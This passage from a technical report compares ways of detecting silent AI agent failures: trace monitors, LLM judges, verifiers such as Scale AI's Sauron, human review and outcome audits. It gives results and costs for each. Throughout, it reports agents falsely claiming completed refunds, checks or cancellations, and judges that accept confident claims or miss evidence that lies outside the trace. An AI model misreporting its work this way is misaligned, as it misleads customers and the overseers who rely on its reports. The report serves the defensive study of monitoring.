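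Other incidents had little to do with what the model wrote. In the longest one, backups to an external drive failed because the operating system had blocked the backup job. It also blocked the tools used to investigate, which returned empty results that the diagnostic software recorded as normal. A monitor that cannot distinguish an empty result from a lack of permission will report blocked checks as normal.

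A person found roughly 70% of the failures by looking at the assistant's output, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or had never arrived. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks found almost none. But Wu limited the study's 22 incidents to ones that had gone unnoticed for a time, which excluded any failure that the tests caught immediately. For the same reason, the study cannot show what share of the assistant's failures were silent.

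The classification is also uncertain because Wu, who operates the assistant, did it with Claude, the AI model that had helped build the system, and no independent person checked their labels. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The study also leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, and some of these may have lasted longer than 60 days.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a later attempt to automate the owner's reading. The program applies five fixed rules to the assistant's messages and passes anything suspicious to an LLM judge. In 16 of 24 incidents (the original 22 plus two more), there was no message content for the program to examine. A program that reads only delivered messages will not detect a missing report, though a person might. In tests, the fixed rules caught all six examples of known problems but none of the four examples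 of new problems. The program then ran live for 12 days without raising an alarm, so there is no evidence yet of how often its live alarms would be right.

### Who detects cloud incidents

Large cloud companies record who or what first reported each incident. In *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (2023), Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues found that monitors detected 96.7% of incidents across 306 Microsoft services in 2022. Customers and engineers reported most of the rest. On average, customer-reported incidents took about 10.7 times as long to detect as monitor-reported ones.

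Although monitors created 96.7% of the incidents, they may have missed more than 3.3% of failures. A monitor's alarm automatically creates an incident, even if the problem is trivial, whereas a failure that the monitors miss becomes an incident only if a person reports it. Suppose monitors create 967 incidents and people report 33. If 600 of the monitor incidents need no action, people found 33 of the remaining 400, or about 8%. Ganatra and colleagues found that engineers ignored a large share of the incidents in some services, although not in most.

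They also looked at repairs to monitoring after serious incidents that monitors had missed or detected late. In about 40% of cases, the repair added a new monitor. Only about 13% involved faulty alarm logic, such as a threshold set too high. The most common problem was therefore that nobody had decided to watch for the failure. About 27% of the incidents led to outages, so human reports are not limited to subtle errors.

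Monitors detected a smaller share of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services than in its other cloud services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The study used incidents from June 2020 to February 2024.

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
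| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitor reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among human reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |

False alarms do not explain the gap. With them excluded from both groups, people still reported about 39% of incidents in AI services and 14% in the others.

One explanation is that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and often used monitors adapted from older kinds of software. Another is that a model can return a poor answer while the service works normally. Chen and colleagues call this "invalid inference", and it accounted for 14.5% of the high-severity AI incidents they analysed. Most of these cases involved poor answers, and the rest involved faulty content filters that let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests. Users often discovered invalid inference themselves.

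The 38.3% and the 14.5% measure different things. People can report a crash that no monitor covered, and the 14.5% applies only to high-severity incidents. Neither figure is the share of agent failures that monitoring misses, because most of these incidents concerned the service that runs the model rather than the actions an agent took with it. But if the service returns a poor answer without an error, an agent may act on that answer.

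Even for conventional services, the share of incidents reported by people depends heavily on how researchers choose the incidents. Two studies both used Microsoft's records, but the share was at most 3.3% in one and 13.7% in the other.

### Bug reports about agents

Public bug reports show a similar range for agents. Chen, Chen and colleagues studied 255 bugs in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026). These bugs appear only when a model behaves in a particular way and the harness handles that behaviour badly. Codex and Gemini-CLI are ready-made agents used mainly for programming, while LangChain and CrewAI are toolkits for building agents.

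| Project | Bugs studied | Silent errors | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82 | 68% | 2% |
| Gemini-CLI | 90 | 37% | 26% |
| LangChain | 47 | 11% | 79% |
| CrewAI | 36 | 39% | 25% |
| All four | 255 | 42% | 28% |

In one Codex report, the agent had edited several files when the harness summarized its conversation history to save space. The summary left out the edits, so the agent started planning again as if it had done nothing. In another, the agent claimed to have run a series of checks in a web browser, although it lacked the necessary tools and the log contained no such calls. A pattern monitor could catch the second error by comparing the claimed actions with the tool calls. The first would be harder to catch, because an agent may have good reasons to make a new plan.

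The 42% is close to the share in distributed systems, but this may be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues classified the symptoms of only 255 bugs, 8.4% of the issues they read. The rest included network problems and other ordinary software faults. Studies with a broader selection found far more crashes. In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026), crashes and errors made up 54% of bugs and unexpected output only 10%. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), 47% of agent bugs from GitHub and 60.6% of those from Stack Overflow caused crashes.

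Someone building an agent is likely to report that a toolkit crashes on startup, while someone using a finished agent is more likely to see it do the wrong thing. Reports from builders may therefore understate the share of failures in finished agents that are silent.

### How selection changes the silent share

People are less likely to notice and report a refund that is $6 too small than a refund page that crashes, so silent failures seem rarer than they are.

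Other biases work in the opposite direction, by undercounting visible failures. Software often recovers from a crash by restarting, and an engineer may fix a familiar error without opening a ticket. Developers also combine duplicate reports, so a crash that affects thousands of people may count once. Researchers can add to the bias when they choose which reports to study. Gazzola and colleagues found that just over half of failures were silent (44 of 83), but they had discarded reports that contained only technical crash data. If they had included another 40 crashes, the silent share would have been 36%.

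A simple calculation shows how much reporting matters. Let *t* be the silent share of tickets, and let *k* be how likely a silent failure is to produce a ticket compared with a visible one. The true silent share is then

(*t* / *k*) / (*t* / *k* + 1 − *t*).

If 39% of tickets are for silent failures, as in the average distributed system, the true share of failures that are silent could vary widely. The values of *k* below are invented.

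| A silent failure is... | *k* | True silent share |
|---|---|---|
| a third as likely to produce a ticket | 1/3 | 66% |
| equally likely | 1 | 39% |
| twice as likely | 2 | 24% |

The right value of *k* is hard to find because nobody has a complete list of failures. Comparing two sources of reports can help, as in the earlier method, which estimated unseen failures from the overlap between complaints and audits. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared outages that cloud companies announced with problems that users reported on another site. Major failures sometimes appeared in both sources, but the overlap was small when the comparison included minor ones. In about two thirds of reports about GitHub, users said that the website was down, while the company also listed smaller problems with particular functions. User reports are therefore a poor source for estimating how often less visible failures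 occur.

Even a complete set of tickets would not show what share of failed runs failed silently, because a ticket usually describes a defect rather than each time it caused harm. If one bug crashes 10 requests and another silently corrupts 990, only half of the tickets describe a silent failure, even though 99% of the failed requests failed silently.

### How far the figures apply to agents

The figures apply most directly to the ordinary software that agents run on. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault in a gateway, a program that passes requests to language models. When two requests from the same conversation arrived together, each read the history, added its own message and saved the result. The second save erased the first message. Every request returned a success code, but the model lost part of the conversation. The developers noticed only because a test of the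 model's consistency gave unexpectedly low scores. Databases have long had the same kind of fault, and there is little reason to expect it to be rarer in agent software.

The figures are a weaker guide to mistakes that the model makes. A software bug usually recurs under the same conditions, so developers can reproduce it, fix it and write a rule against it. An agent may refund the wrong order once and the right one on the next attempt. An agent's correct behaviour is also less likely to be written down. In 87% of the silent failures that Lou and colleagues studied, the system did not behave as its documentation or settings specified. ZooKeeper's rule for deleting a record is the same for every user, but the right order to refund depends on what the customer wrote.

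Users of distributed systems are often engineers who can read logs and compare the results of different commands, but a shop's customer sees only the agent's reply and perhaps a bank statement. Silent mistakes by customer-service agents may therefore go unreported more often than silent failures in databases, which would make ticket counts even less complete.

The 39% is not an estimate of what a content monitor would miss, because many of the users who explained how they discovered the failure had found the sign in logs or files. A monitor that examined the same material might have raised an alarm.

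## Whether reading the contents of a trace closes the gap

A content monitor reads the messages, arguments and tool results that a status monitor does not check, so it should catch many failures that produce no error. When it misses one, either the trace did not contain the evidence or the monitor failed to use it. A better model or prompt may help in the second case, but not when the only evidence is outside the trace, such as in a shop's database or a customer's memory.

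### A limit on every monitor

A result from statistics helps to tell the two cases apart. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) states it for privacy attacks, but it applies to any detector that answers yes or no:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *D*.

The detection rate is the share of wrong runs that the monitor flags, or one minus the blind share. *D* is the total variation distance between what the monitor sees on wrong runs and what it sees on right ones. It is 0 if wrong and right runs look the same to the monitor, and 1 if they never look alike.

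Suppose a refund agent's traces come in three types.

| What the trace shows | Wrong runs | Right runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refunded item does not match the complaint | 40% | 2% | +38 |
| The customer bought two identical items and the agent did not ask which one broke | 35% | 18% | +17 |
| Nothing unusual | 25% | 80% | −55 |

A monitor can only choose which types to flag. Each type it flags adds the "wrong runs" figure to its detection rate and the "right runs" figure to its false-alarm rate. Flagging the types with a positive difference gives the largest gap between the two rates, 55 points, with 75% detection and 20% false alarms. *D* is therefore 0.55, and no monitor that reads these traces can achieve a larger gap. The blind share and the false-alarm rate must therefore add up to at least 45%.

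Suppose an LLM judge notices only half of the mismatched items and flags nothing else. It flags 20% of wrong runs and 1% of right ones, a gap of 19 points. Better reading could widen the gap by up to 36 points, to 55, but the remaining 45 would require more evidence.

Operators rarely know *D*, but they can learn something about it from experiments. If a monitor has a gap of 40 points, *D* must be at least 0.40, but a monitor's poor performance does little to show that *D* is low, because a better monitor may exist. To show that the trace lacks the evidence, researchers need right and wrong runs with the same trace.

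### Judges that believe the agent

Advani tested how well LLM judges detect false successes, failed runs in which the agent reports that it completed the task. Five judges read runs from tau2-bench and decided whether the agent had done what the customer asked. Each judge used five prompts, including one with a checklist, one with an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, and one with the agent's final message removed. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's specification, which lists the expected actions.

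| Judge | Whole run | Final message removed | Whole run and specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

The figures are AUROCs for separating false successes from real ones, and the highest under any prompt was 0.640. These judges are no longer among the strongest models, but the specification should have made the task much easier even for them.

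The judges did poorly partly because they trusted confident language. In one failed run, an airline agent told the customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either. Agents write much the same message when the action has worked, so the message is weak evidence of success.

To measure the effect, Advani compared failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which it admitted a problem. An accurate judge would have rated both groups as failures, but three judges gave the runs that claimed success lower failure scores, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the final message improved four of the five judges, but only slightly, so confident language cannot fully explain the judges' errors.

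### A word counter that does better

Advani also trained simple classifiers on labelled runs. They count words and word pairs, give less weight to common ones, and learn which tend to accompany false success. On tasks not in the training data, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85.

According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), the highest AUROC any detector can reach is ½ + *D* − *D*²/2. The classifier's AUROC of 0.83 therefore requires a *D* of at least 0.42, while the best judge's 0.640 requires only 0.15. If the classifier's score is sound, the traces contain much more evidence than the judges used.

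The score should be discounted somewhat, though, because telecom tasks supplied 44% of the real successes but only 2% of the false ones. A detector using only whether a run came from telecom would have an AUROC of about 0.71. Advani's labels may also have raised the score, because every false success had to contain a phrase claiming completion, while the real successes did not have to. This effect seems minor, since a classifier trained without the final message scored only 0.01 lower.

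Tests within a single domain avoid the telecom problem. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, because many useful words are specific to one kind of business. Adding 50 examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83. These results are better evidence that the traces contain usable signs, although some of those signs may only show that a task is hard. To get the same improvement, a company would first have to find 50 to 100 of its own false successes by some other means.

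Advani reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. That comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes seem to have been much more common in its test. The published precision figures imply that they made up about 45% of the runs, compared with 7% in the classifier's test. Even a perfect judge could therefore have found only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs.

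A second comparison, on AppWorld, is also weaker than it looks, because every run in that test had failed. The judges' best AUROC was 0.54 and the classifier's was 0.95, but the score measured only whether a detector could tell which agents had claimed success. A judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure would score about 0.5.

### What the judge sees and what it has to check

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested more directly whether a judge lacks evidence or fails to use it. A scripted agent correctly handled 100 requests at a simulated support desk. Other software then planted one fault at a time to produce 300 wrong runs. The faults included issuing a refund without checking eligibility, refunding the wrong amount and looking up an invented product code. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

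A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these four kinds of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Its input was identical in both cases, so *D* and the gap were both 0. In the same study, a smaller judge detected 99% of all faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

The same model did far better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. When Mohammadi showed it every step but told it to judge only the reply, the gap fell from 100 points to 69, so some of the failures came from the instructions rather than from missing evidence.

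Even the step-by-step judge rarely checked what the agent told the customer. In 50 runs, the agent carried out every step correctly but added a false promise or claim to its reply, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that no tool result mentioned. These false statements came in four wordings. The judge caught one wording every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined. It typically confirmed that all six steps were correct and approved the run without comparing the reply with them.

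Natural failures were harder to detect than planted ones. Mohammadi let the model run the support desk 60 times, and a rule checker found 13 failed runs. The step-by-step judge flagged 6 of them, along with 4 of the 47 other runs. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped there and written a reply that sounded like a solution. This resembles Advani's finding, although Mohammadi used the same model as agent and judge, and that model is small by current standards.

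### A saved value that was never saved

The clearest evidence that a trace can lack the answer comes from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, built 637 pairs of runs, each with a planted fault in one run and not the other. There are 13 kinds of fault, and the verifier checks each run against one written criterion, such as whether a particular tool call succeeded. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, the quantity that *D* limits.

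In a "silent write failure", a tool reports that it saved a value, but the value is missing from the final state. In a "state mismatch", the state contains a different value from the one the agent reported. The researchers created both faults by editing only the state, so the two runs in each pair have identical traces.

| Verifier | What it could read | Silent write failure | State mismatch | All 13 kinds |
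|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, with trace | Trace | −0.20 | −0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gandalf, with trace | Trace and final state | −0.10 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| Archipelago | Final answer and changes to the state | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Sauron | Trace and final state | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Autorubric, an ordinary LLM judge, saw only the trace, so its expected score on the two state faults could not be above zero. Its actual score was far below zero, probably because the scoring rule counts an abstention as a miss on the faulty run and as a false alarm on the clean one. A judge that abstains on 94% of such runs would score −0.94, even though abstaining is sensible when the answer is not in the trace.

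Gandalf's −0.10 has a different explanation. Gandalf had tools for inspecting the final state and could have found the missing value, but access to that state does not guarantee that a verifier checks the right place.

Over the other 11 kinds of fault, Autorubric with the trace averages about 0.94 and Sauron about 0.95. Almost all of Sauron's advantage over a plain judge therefore comes from the two kinds of fault that the trace cannot reveal. All the verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than the ones in Advani's test.

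### How Sauron checks a run

Sauron is Scale AI's own verifier. It works as follows.

1. A small model groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence and writes a short summary of the run. The summary guides the search but does not count as evidence.
2. For each group, an investigator model searches the trace and the final state, reading a limited amount at a time.
3. The investigator proposes factual claims and gives the exact location of the evidence for each.
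4. Sauron retrieves the cited material. Ordinary code compares exact values, and a separate model call checks claims that need interpretation. That call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning cannot influence it.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion. Sauron accepts it only if the verified claims support it.

In one example, an agent had to report a user's February spending. The investigator found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data that a tool had returned. Someone who read only one of the two might not have noticed anything wrong.

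In the fault suite, Sauron detected 97% of faults and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs. An operator would probably see worse results, because the same researchers built both the verifier and the suite. Each criterion also specified what the verifier should look for, while a live monitor has to detect problems that nobody has described.

A second test used 100 natural runs of a personal assistant, with 2,586 criteria that people had labelled as met or unmet. Sauron's results differed from the labels in only 65 cases.

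| Verifier | Unmet criteria it caught | Its "unmet" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron, trace and final state | 97% | 94% |
| Gandalf, final state only | 94% | 90% |
| Autorubric, final answer only | 83% | 53% |

In 62 of the 65 disagreements, Sauron and the annotators differed over how to interpret a criterion rather than over the evidence. For example, one criterion required the date May 22, 2026, and Sauron rejected an answer that omitted the year.

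Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron with parts removed, using F1, a score that combines the two percentages in the table. On a smaller mixed set, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81 without access to the trace and to 0.93 without checks on the investigator's claims. Reading both sources thus contributed more than checking the claims. The method cost about $3 per run in the personal-assistant test and needed an average of 26 written criteria per run, so few companies could apply it to every customer request.

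### Access to the finished work

Access to the state helps more for some tasks than for others. In *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models judged agents' runs with and without tools for inspecting the result or searching the web. The tools raised average F1 by about 13 points for each of the two models tested, but GPT-5-mini gained 2 points on database tasks and 31 on presentation slides. This is probably because a database trace already contains query results as text, while a record of mouse clicks may not show how the slide ended up.

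A stronger model can make up for some missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, slightly more than GPT-5-mini's 72.4 with them. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 64.5 without tools, but 77.3 with them, which is higher than Gemini's score without tools.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared a program that reads an application's exact state with an LLM judge that reads the agent's trace. The program's verdict matched the human verdict in 113 of 120 runs, and the judge's matched in 95. Such a program must encode what the task requires, which is the usual difficulty with output verification.

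A judge can also reject good work because evidence is missing or overlooked. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that focused on the last screenshot and ignored earlier ones showing that the agent had finished the task. More careful reading could prevent that mistake, but it could not help in other cases, where the agent had changed a setting correctly but no screenshot showed the change.

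### Cheaper ways to read tool results

A monitor can use more of the trace without calling a language model. Dubey added nine measurements of tool results to the statistical monitor described earlier. Some test whether a result is related to the query, is consistent with other results, has a valid data format or contains unusual characters.

Overall detection rose from 28% to 59%, and detection of garbled data rose from 7% to 90%. The new measurements made no difference in some of the test systems, where the planted corruption did not change the text of the results.

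The improvement was smaller when the old and new measurements shared a single limit on false alarms. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 45%, and detection of behavioural faults such as loops fell from 74% to 73%. Some of the larger gain may therefore have come from allowing more alarms.

Dubey also compared the monitor with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge detected 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. Dubey had assumed rates of 90% and 2% when designing a system to combine the judge with the monitor. The judge caught all 21 runs in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted content. The statistical monitor caught every run with corrupted content in the same collection.

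The monitor's perfect score is not typical, since it did much worse on corrupted content in other collections. But the comparison shows that a judge can miss evidence that a far simpler program finds in the same run. Such a program can detect damaged text from statistical patterns alone, while recognising goal drift requires understanding the request. Advani's judge and classifier caught partly different failures, but combining them raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855.

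### Which errors need a source outside the trace

Better reading could catch an error if a correct run could not have left exactly the same trace. That is almost certainly true of a refund that does not match the complaint, a refund without the required eligibility check, or a promise that no tool call supports. Judges still miss some of these errors, but a stronger model or a more specific instruction can help. Telling the judge to compare every claim in the reply with a tool result would address the weakness that Mohammadi found.

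If a correct run could have left the same trace, the operator needs another source of evidence. For a silent write failure, that source is the stored record. In the earlier examples, it was a second query or a reply from the customer.

Operators can change what the trace contains. If the harness reads a record back after each change and stores the result in the trace, any monitor that compares the value written with the value read back can detect a silent write failure. This is a form of output verification. Leaving arguments and tool results out of the trace can only lower *D* or leave it unchanged.

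## How the four checks compare and combine

An operator can use several checks on the same agent, but each one adds overhead, and a second check helps little if it misses the same errors as the first.

| | Trace monitoring | Output verification | Spot-checks by people | Outcome audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it sees** | Messages, tool calls, tool results and timings | The answer or the stored records | Whatever the reviewer opens, usually the request, trace and result | Later events, such as complaints, disputes and reverted changes |
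| **What it needs in advance** | Rules, or past runs to learn from | A statement of what the task required | Reviewers who know the work, and a random sample | A log of claimed effects and a record from another source |
| **When it reports** | During the run or just after it | At the end of the run | Hours or days later | Weeks or months later |
| **Cost per run** | Under a millisecond of computing per step, or at least one model call for an LLM judge | Almost nothing for ordinary code, up to several dollars for a model that investigates | Minutes of a person's time for each run in the sample | Little for the log, plus staff time to trace each mismatch |
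| **What it typically misses** | Valid calls with wrong values, and wrong data that looks normal | Requirements that nobody wrote down, and mistakes in the reference | Rare errors outside the sample, and plausible wrong answers | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

### What verification costs

Verification costs vary widely even for the same work. Sanayei and colleagues ran five verifiers with the same model on the same 100 personal-assistant runs, and total costs ranged from $76 to $2,058. The most expensive verifier was no more accurate than one that cost $388. Sauron, the most accurate, cost $298. Sauron took 17 minutes to grade ten runs one after another, which is acceptable for a weekly report but slow for a customer waiting in a chat.

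Whether the extra calls help depends on the kind of failure. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested a harness that diagnoses a failure and then chooses a remedy, such as retrying or fetching new data. They planted faults in 100 simulated tasks, ran the harness with and without a verifier, and counted every call to a tool, model or verifier.

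| Planted fault | Verifier | Tasks completed correctly | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually produces an error signal | Off | 99.3% | 2.30 |
| Usually produces an error signal | On | 99.3% | 3.30 |
| Wrong but plausible result | Off | 82.4% | 1.74 |
| Wrong but plausible result | On | 100% | 3.12 |

When faults were visible, the verifier added a call to every task without improving the results. It removed every wrong answer when faults were silent, but raised the number of calls by 79%. The perfect score comes from simulated tasks with known answers, so a live verifier would do worse. Counting calls also treats a quick database lookup and a long model call as equal, so the difference in price could be much larger than the difference in calls.

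### A monitor and a verifier on the same runs

On the same runs, Dubey's monitor caught 54% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 17%, and the verifier that recomputes totals caught 60% with no false alarms. Suppose an agent with these two checks completes 10,000 runs in a month and gets 500 wrong, and a person needs three minutes to look into each alarm, slightly more than a correct review took in the HANSEL experiment.

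| | Monitor | Verifier with no false alarms | Verifier at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs caught | 270 | 300 | 300 |
| False alarms | 1,615 | 0 | about 440 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 14% | 100% | about 41% |
| Time to review all alarms | 94 hours | 15 hours | about 37 hours |

The last column assumes a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, the 95% upper confidence limit given no false alarms in 63 correct runs. At that rate, about 440 of the 9,500 correct runs would raise false alarms. Including Dubey's 64 later correct runs, which also raised none, lowers that upper limit to about 220 runs.

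The monitor costs almost nothing to run, but it takes about 21 minutes of staff time for each error it finds, compared with three to seven minutes for the verifier. The monitor may still be worth keeping if it finds errors that the verifier misses.

### When both checks miss the same errors

The number of errors the two checks catch together depends on their detection rates and on how much their catches overlap. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a wrong run is 0.46 × 0.40, or 18.4%, so together they would miss 92 of the 500 wrong runs and catch 408. If the verifier catches every error the monitor catches, the monitor adds no detections.

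| Overlap | Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the monitor's catches are among the verifier's | 270 | 300 | 200 |
| Misses are independent | 162 | 408 | 92 |
| As little overlap as possible | 70 | 500 | 0 |

Assuming that checks miss faults independently is probably too optimistic when they use the same evidence. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that keeps no running total, on 1,002 runs with planted faults. Both monitors caught 372 of the faults, exactly one caught 330, and neither caught 300. About 204 faults would have escaped both monitors if their misses had been independent, and 357 would have if the weaker monitor had caught only faults that the stronger one also caught. The actual count of 300 is closer to the second figure.

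A monitor and a verifier may share fewer misses, since they look for different things. To find out, the operator could review a sample of the runs that neither check flagged (roughly 8,000 if the verifier raises no false alarms). About 1.2% of those runs are wrong if the misses are independent, and about 2.5% if they overlap completely. A sample of 200 would contain about 2 wrong runs in the first case and about 5 in the second.

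These numbers are too close to reliably tell independent misses from complete overlap. Suppose the operator concludes that the overlap is complete after finding four or more errors, and that misses are independent otherwise. This rule would give the wrong answer about 20% of the time if misses are independent and 27% of the time if the overlap is complete.

To reduce both risks to about 5%, the operator needs a sample of roughly

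*n* = [1.645 × (√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)]²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two possible error rates. With rates of 1.15% and 2.47%, this comes to about 1,070 reviews, or 53 hours of work. The sample would contain about 12 errors in one case and 26 in the other. Reviewers who recognise only 60% of errors would need to read about 1,800 runs.

Reading runs that the monitor flagged and the verifier passed is a much easier way to find out whether the monitor catches errors the verifier misses. If the two checks miss errors independently, 108 of these 1,723 runs are wrong, and a random sample of 50 would include at least one error 96% of the time. If the monitor misses every error that the verifier misses, none of these runs is wrong. Reviewing 50 runs is therefore enough to tell these two cases apart, but it doesn't show how many errors both checks missed.

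The same figures help the operator decide which runs reviewers should check. If the monitor and the verifier miss errors independently, reviewers would find one more error for every 16 of the monitor's extra alarms they check. Checking randomly chosen runs that the verifier passed would take nearly 50 reviews per error. If the monitor misses every error the verifier misses, its extra alarms would lead reviewers to no more errors, and random review would be better.

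When the operator knows which calls a task requires, improving the verifier may help more than adding a monitor. Dubey's required-calls check raised detection to 93% on new runs. At that rate, the two verification checks would catch 465 of the 500 errors, while the monitor and the totals check would catch 408 if their misses were independent.

### Choosing checks for a task

Checking every run is worthwhile if

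*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the share of runs that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that the check catches, *L* is the loss that catching an error prevents, and *c* is the cost of checking one run, including time spent on false alarms. Suppose a verifier costs $3 per run and catches 90% of errors. If 5% of runs are wrong, it pays for itself when catching an error saves more than $67. If 1% are wrong, that figure rises to $333. Checking every $58 refund this way would therefore cost more than it saved, unless mistakes also drove customers away.

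How much loss a late check can prevent depends on whether staff can undo the error. If they can, finding it the next day may prevent most of the harm. Only a check before the action can prevent the loss from an irreversible error, although later checks can still help avoid similar losses.

Two invented tasks show how much the best mix can differ.

| | Sorting support messages by topic | Paying new suppliers |
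|---|---|---|
| Runs per week | 50,000 | 40 |
| Typical loss from an error | A short delay | $20,000, often unrecoverable |
| Independent record | Log of messages that staff pass to another team | Purchase orders and bank details that suppliers gave earlier |
| Cost of a $3 verifier | $150,000 a week | $120 a week |
| False alarms at a rate of 17% | About 8,500 a week | About 7 a week |

An outcome audit is the best main check for the support messages. When the agent sends a billing question to the repairs team, someone there usually passes it on, and the log records the correction within a day or so. A status monitor can detect an outage that stops the sorting altogether. Reviewing a weekly sample of perhaps 200 messages would help find those that the wrong team answered instead of passing on, since the log doesn't show these errors. Investigating 8,500 false alarms would cost far more than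 the delays.

The harness should hold each payment until ordinary code has checked the amount against the purchase order and the account against the supplier's details on file. A person can then approve all 40 in about two hours, though approval alone would be weak protection because reviewers miss many wrong answers. A monitor that is too noisy for the support messages could be useful here, because pausing seven correct payments a week does little harm. An audit of suppliers' monthly statements comes too late to stop a bad transfer, but it can expose a wrong amount in a purchase order, which the verifier would miss because it treats the order as correct.

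An operator can also make a task more reversible. Suresh Babu and Agrawal note that read-only tools can usually be retried safely, while purchases and account changes need stronger verification and possibly human confirmation. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), 90% of retailers limit agents to looking things up. This limit prevents an agent from sending a wrong refund, but someone may still act on its wrong advice.

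Tasks with no independent record are the hardest to check. If an agent recommends an insurance policy over the phone, there may be no correct answer to compare with, and the customer may discover a gap in cover only after an accident years later. The operator then has to rely mainly on people who know the policies to review a sample of calls. It could also create a record by asking customers a week later what they think their policy covers.

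### What organisations use now

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that organisations record their agents' work more often than they check it. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026) draws on 1,340 responses from late 2025, most from people at technology companies. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) covers companies already using agents or trying them out. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents, but only 31 of those with deployed systems answered the question about checks.

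| Check | LangChain | Dynatrace | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 89% have some way to observe agents; 62% can inspect individual steps | 52% use logs, metrics and tracing tools; 47% detect anomalies automatically | – |
| Results | 52% use test sets; 37% evaluate live runs | 59% track how well and how fast agents complete tasks | 52% use an LLM judge; 42% use rules |
| Review by people | 60% of those that evaluate agents | 47% review outputs | 74% |

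The percentages are not comparable across columns because the questions and respondents differ. LangChain and Dynatrace also sell software for observing agents, so their respondents may use such tools more than most companies do. Still, the gap within LangChain's survey is large. Many companies could use a trace to investigate a complaint but have no routine check that would find the error before someone complains.

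Testing before release does not close that gap. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of 140 readers and panel members of VentureBeat, a technology news site. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% said an agent or other language-model feature had passed testing and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. This is a share of organisations, not of agents, so a company with a hundred agents is included even if it had only one such failure.

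Human review seems to be growing. The consulting firm KPMG found that 63% of organisations required people to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% in early 2025. Among organisations with autonomous agents in the VentureBeat surveys, the share expecting to keep human approval for changes to live systems rose from 20% in July 2026 to 42% in August. Such a fast rise is doubtful, since each survey used a different group of volunteers.

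Most of these figures do not distinguish approval of every action from spot-checks of finished runs. At some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, an LLM judge scores its confidence in each response, experts review the low-confidence responses, and the team also samples the high-confidence ones at random.

Outcome audits are the least well documented of the four checks. Dynatrace's 59% does not necessarily measure them, because an agent can score well on completed tasks while reporting false successes. Pan and colleagues describe insurance agents whose developers learn about mistakes only through later financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.
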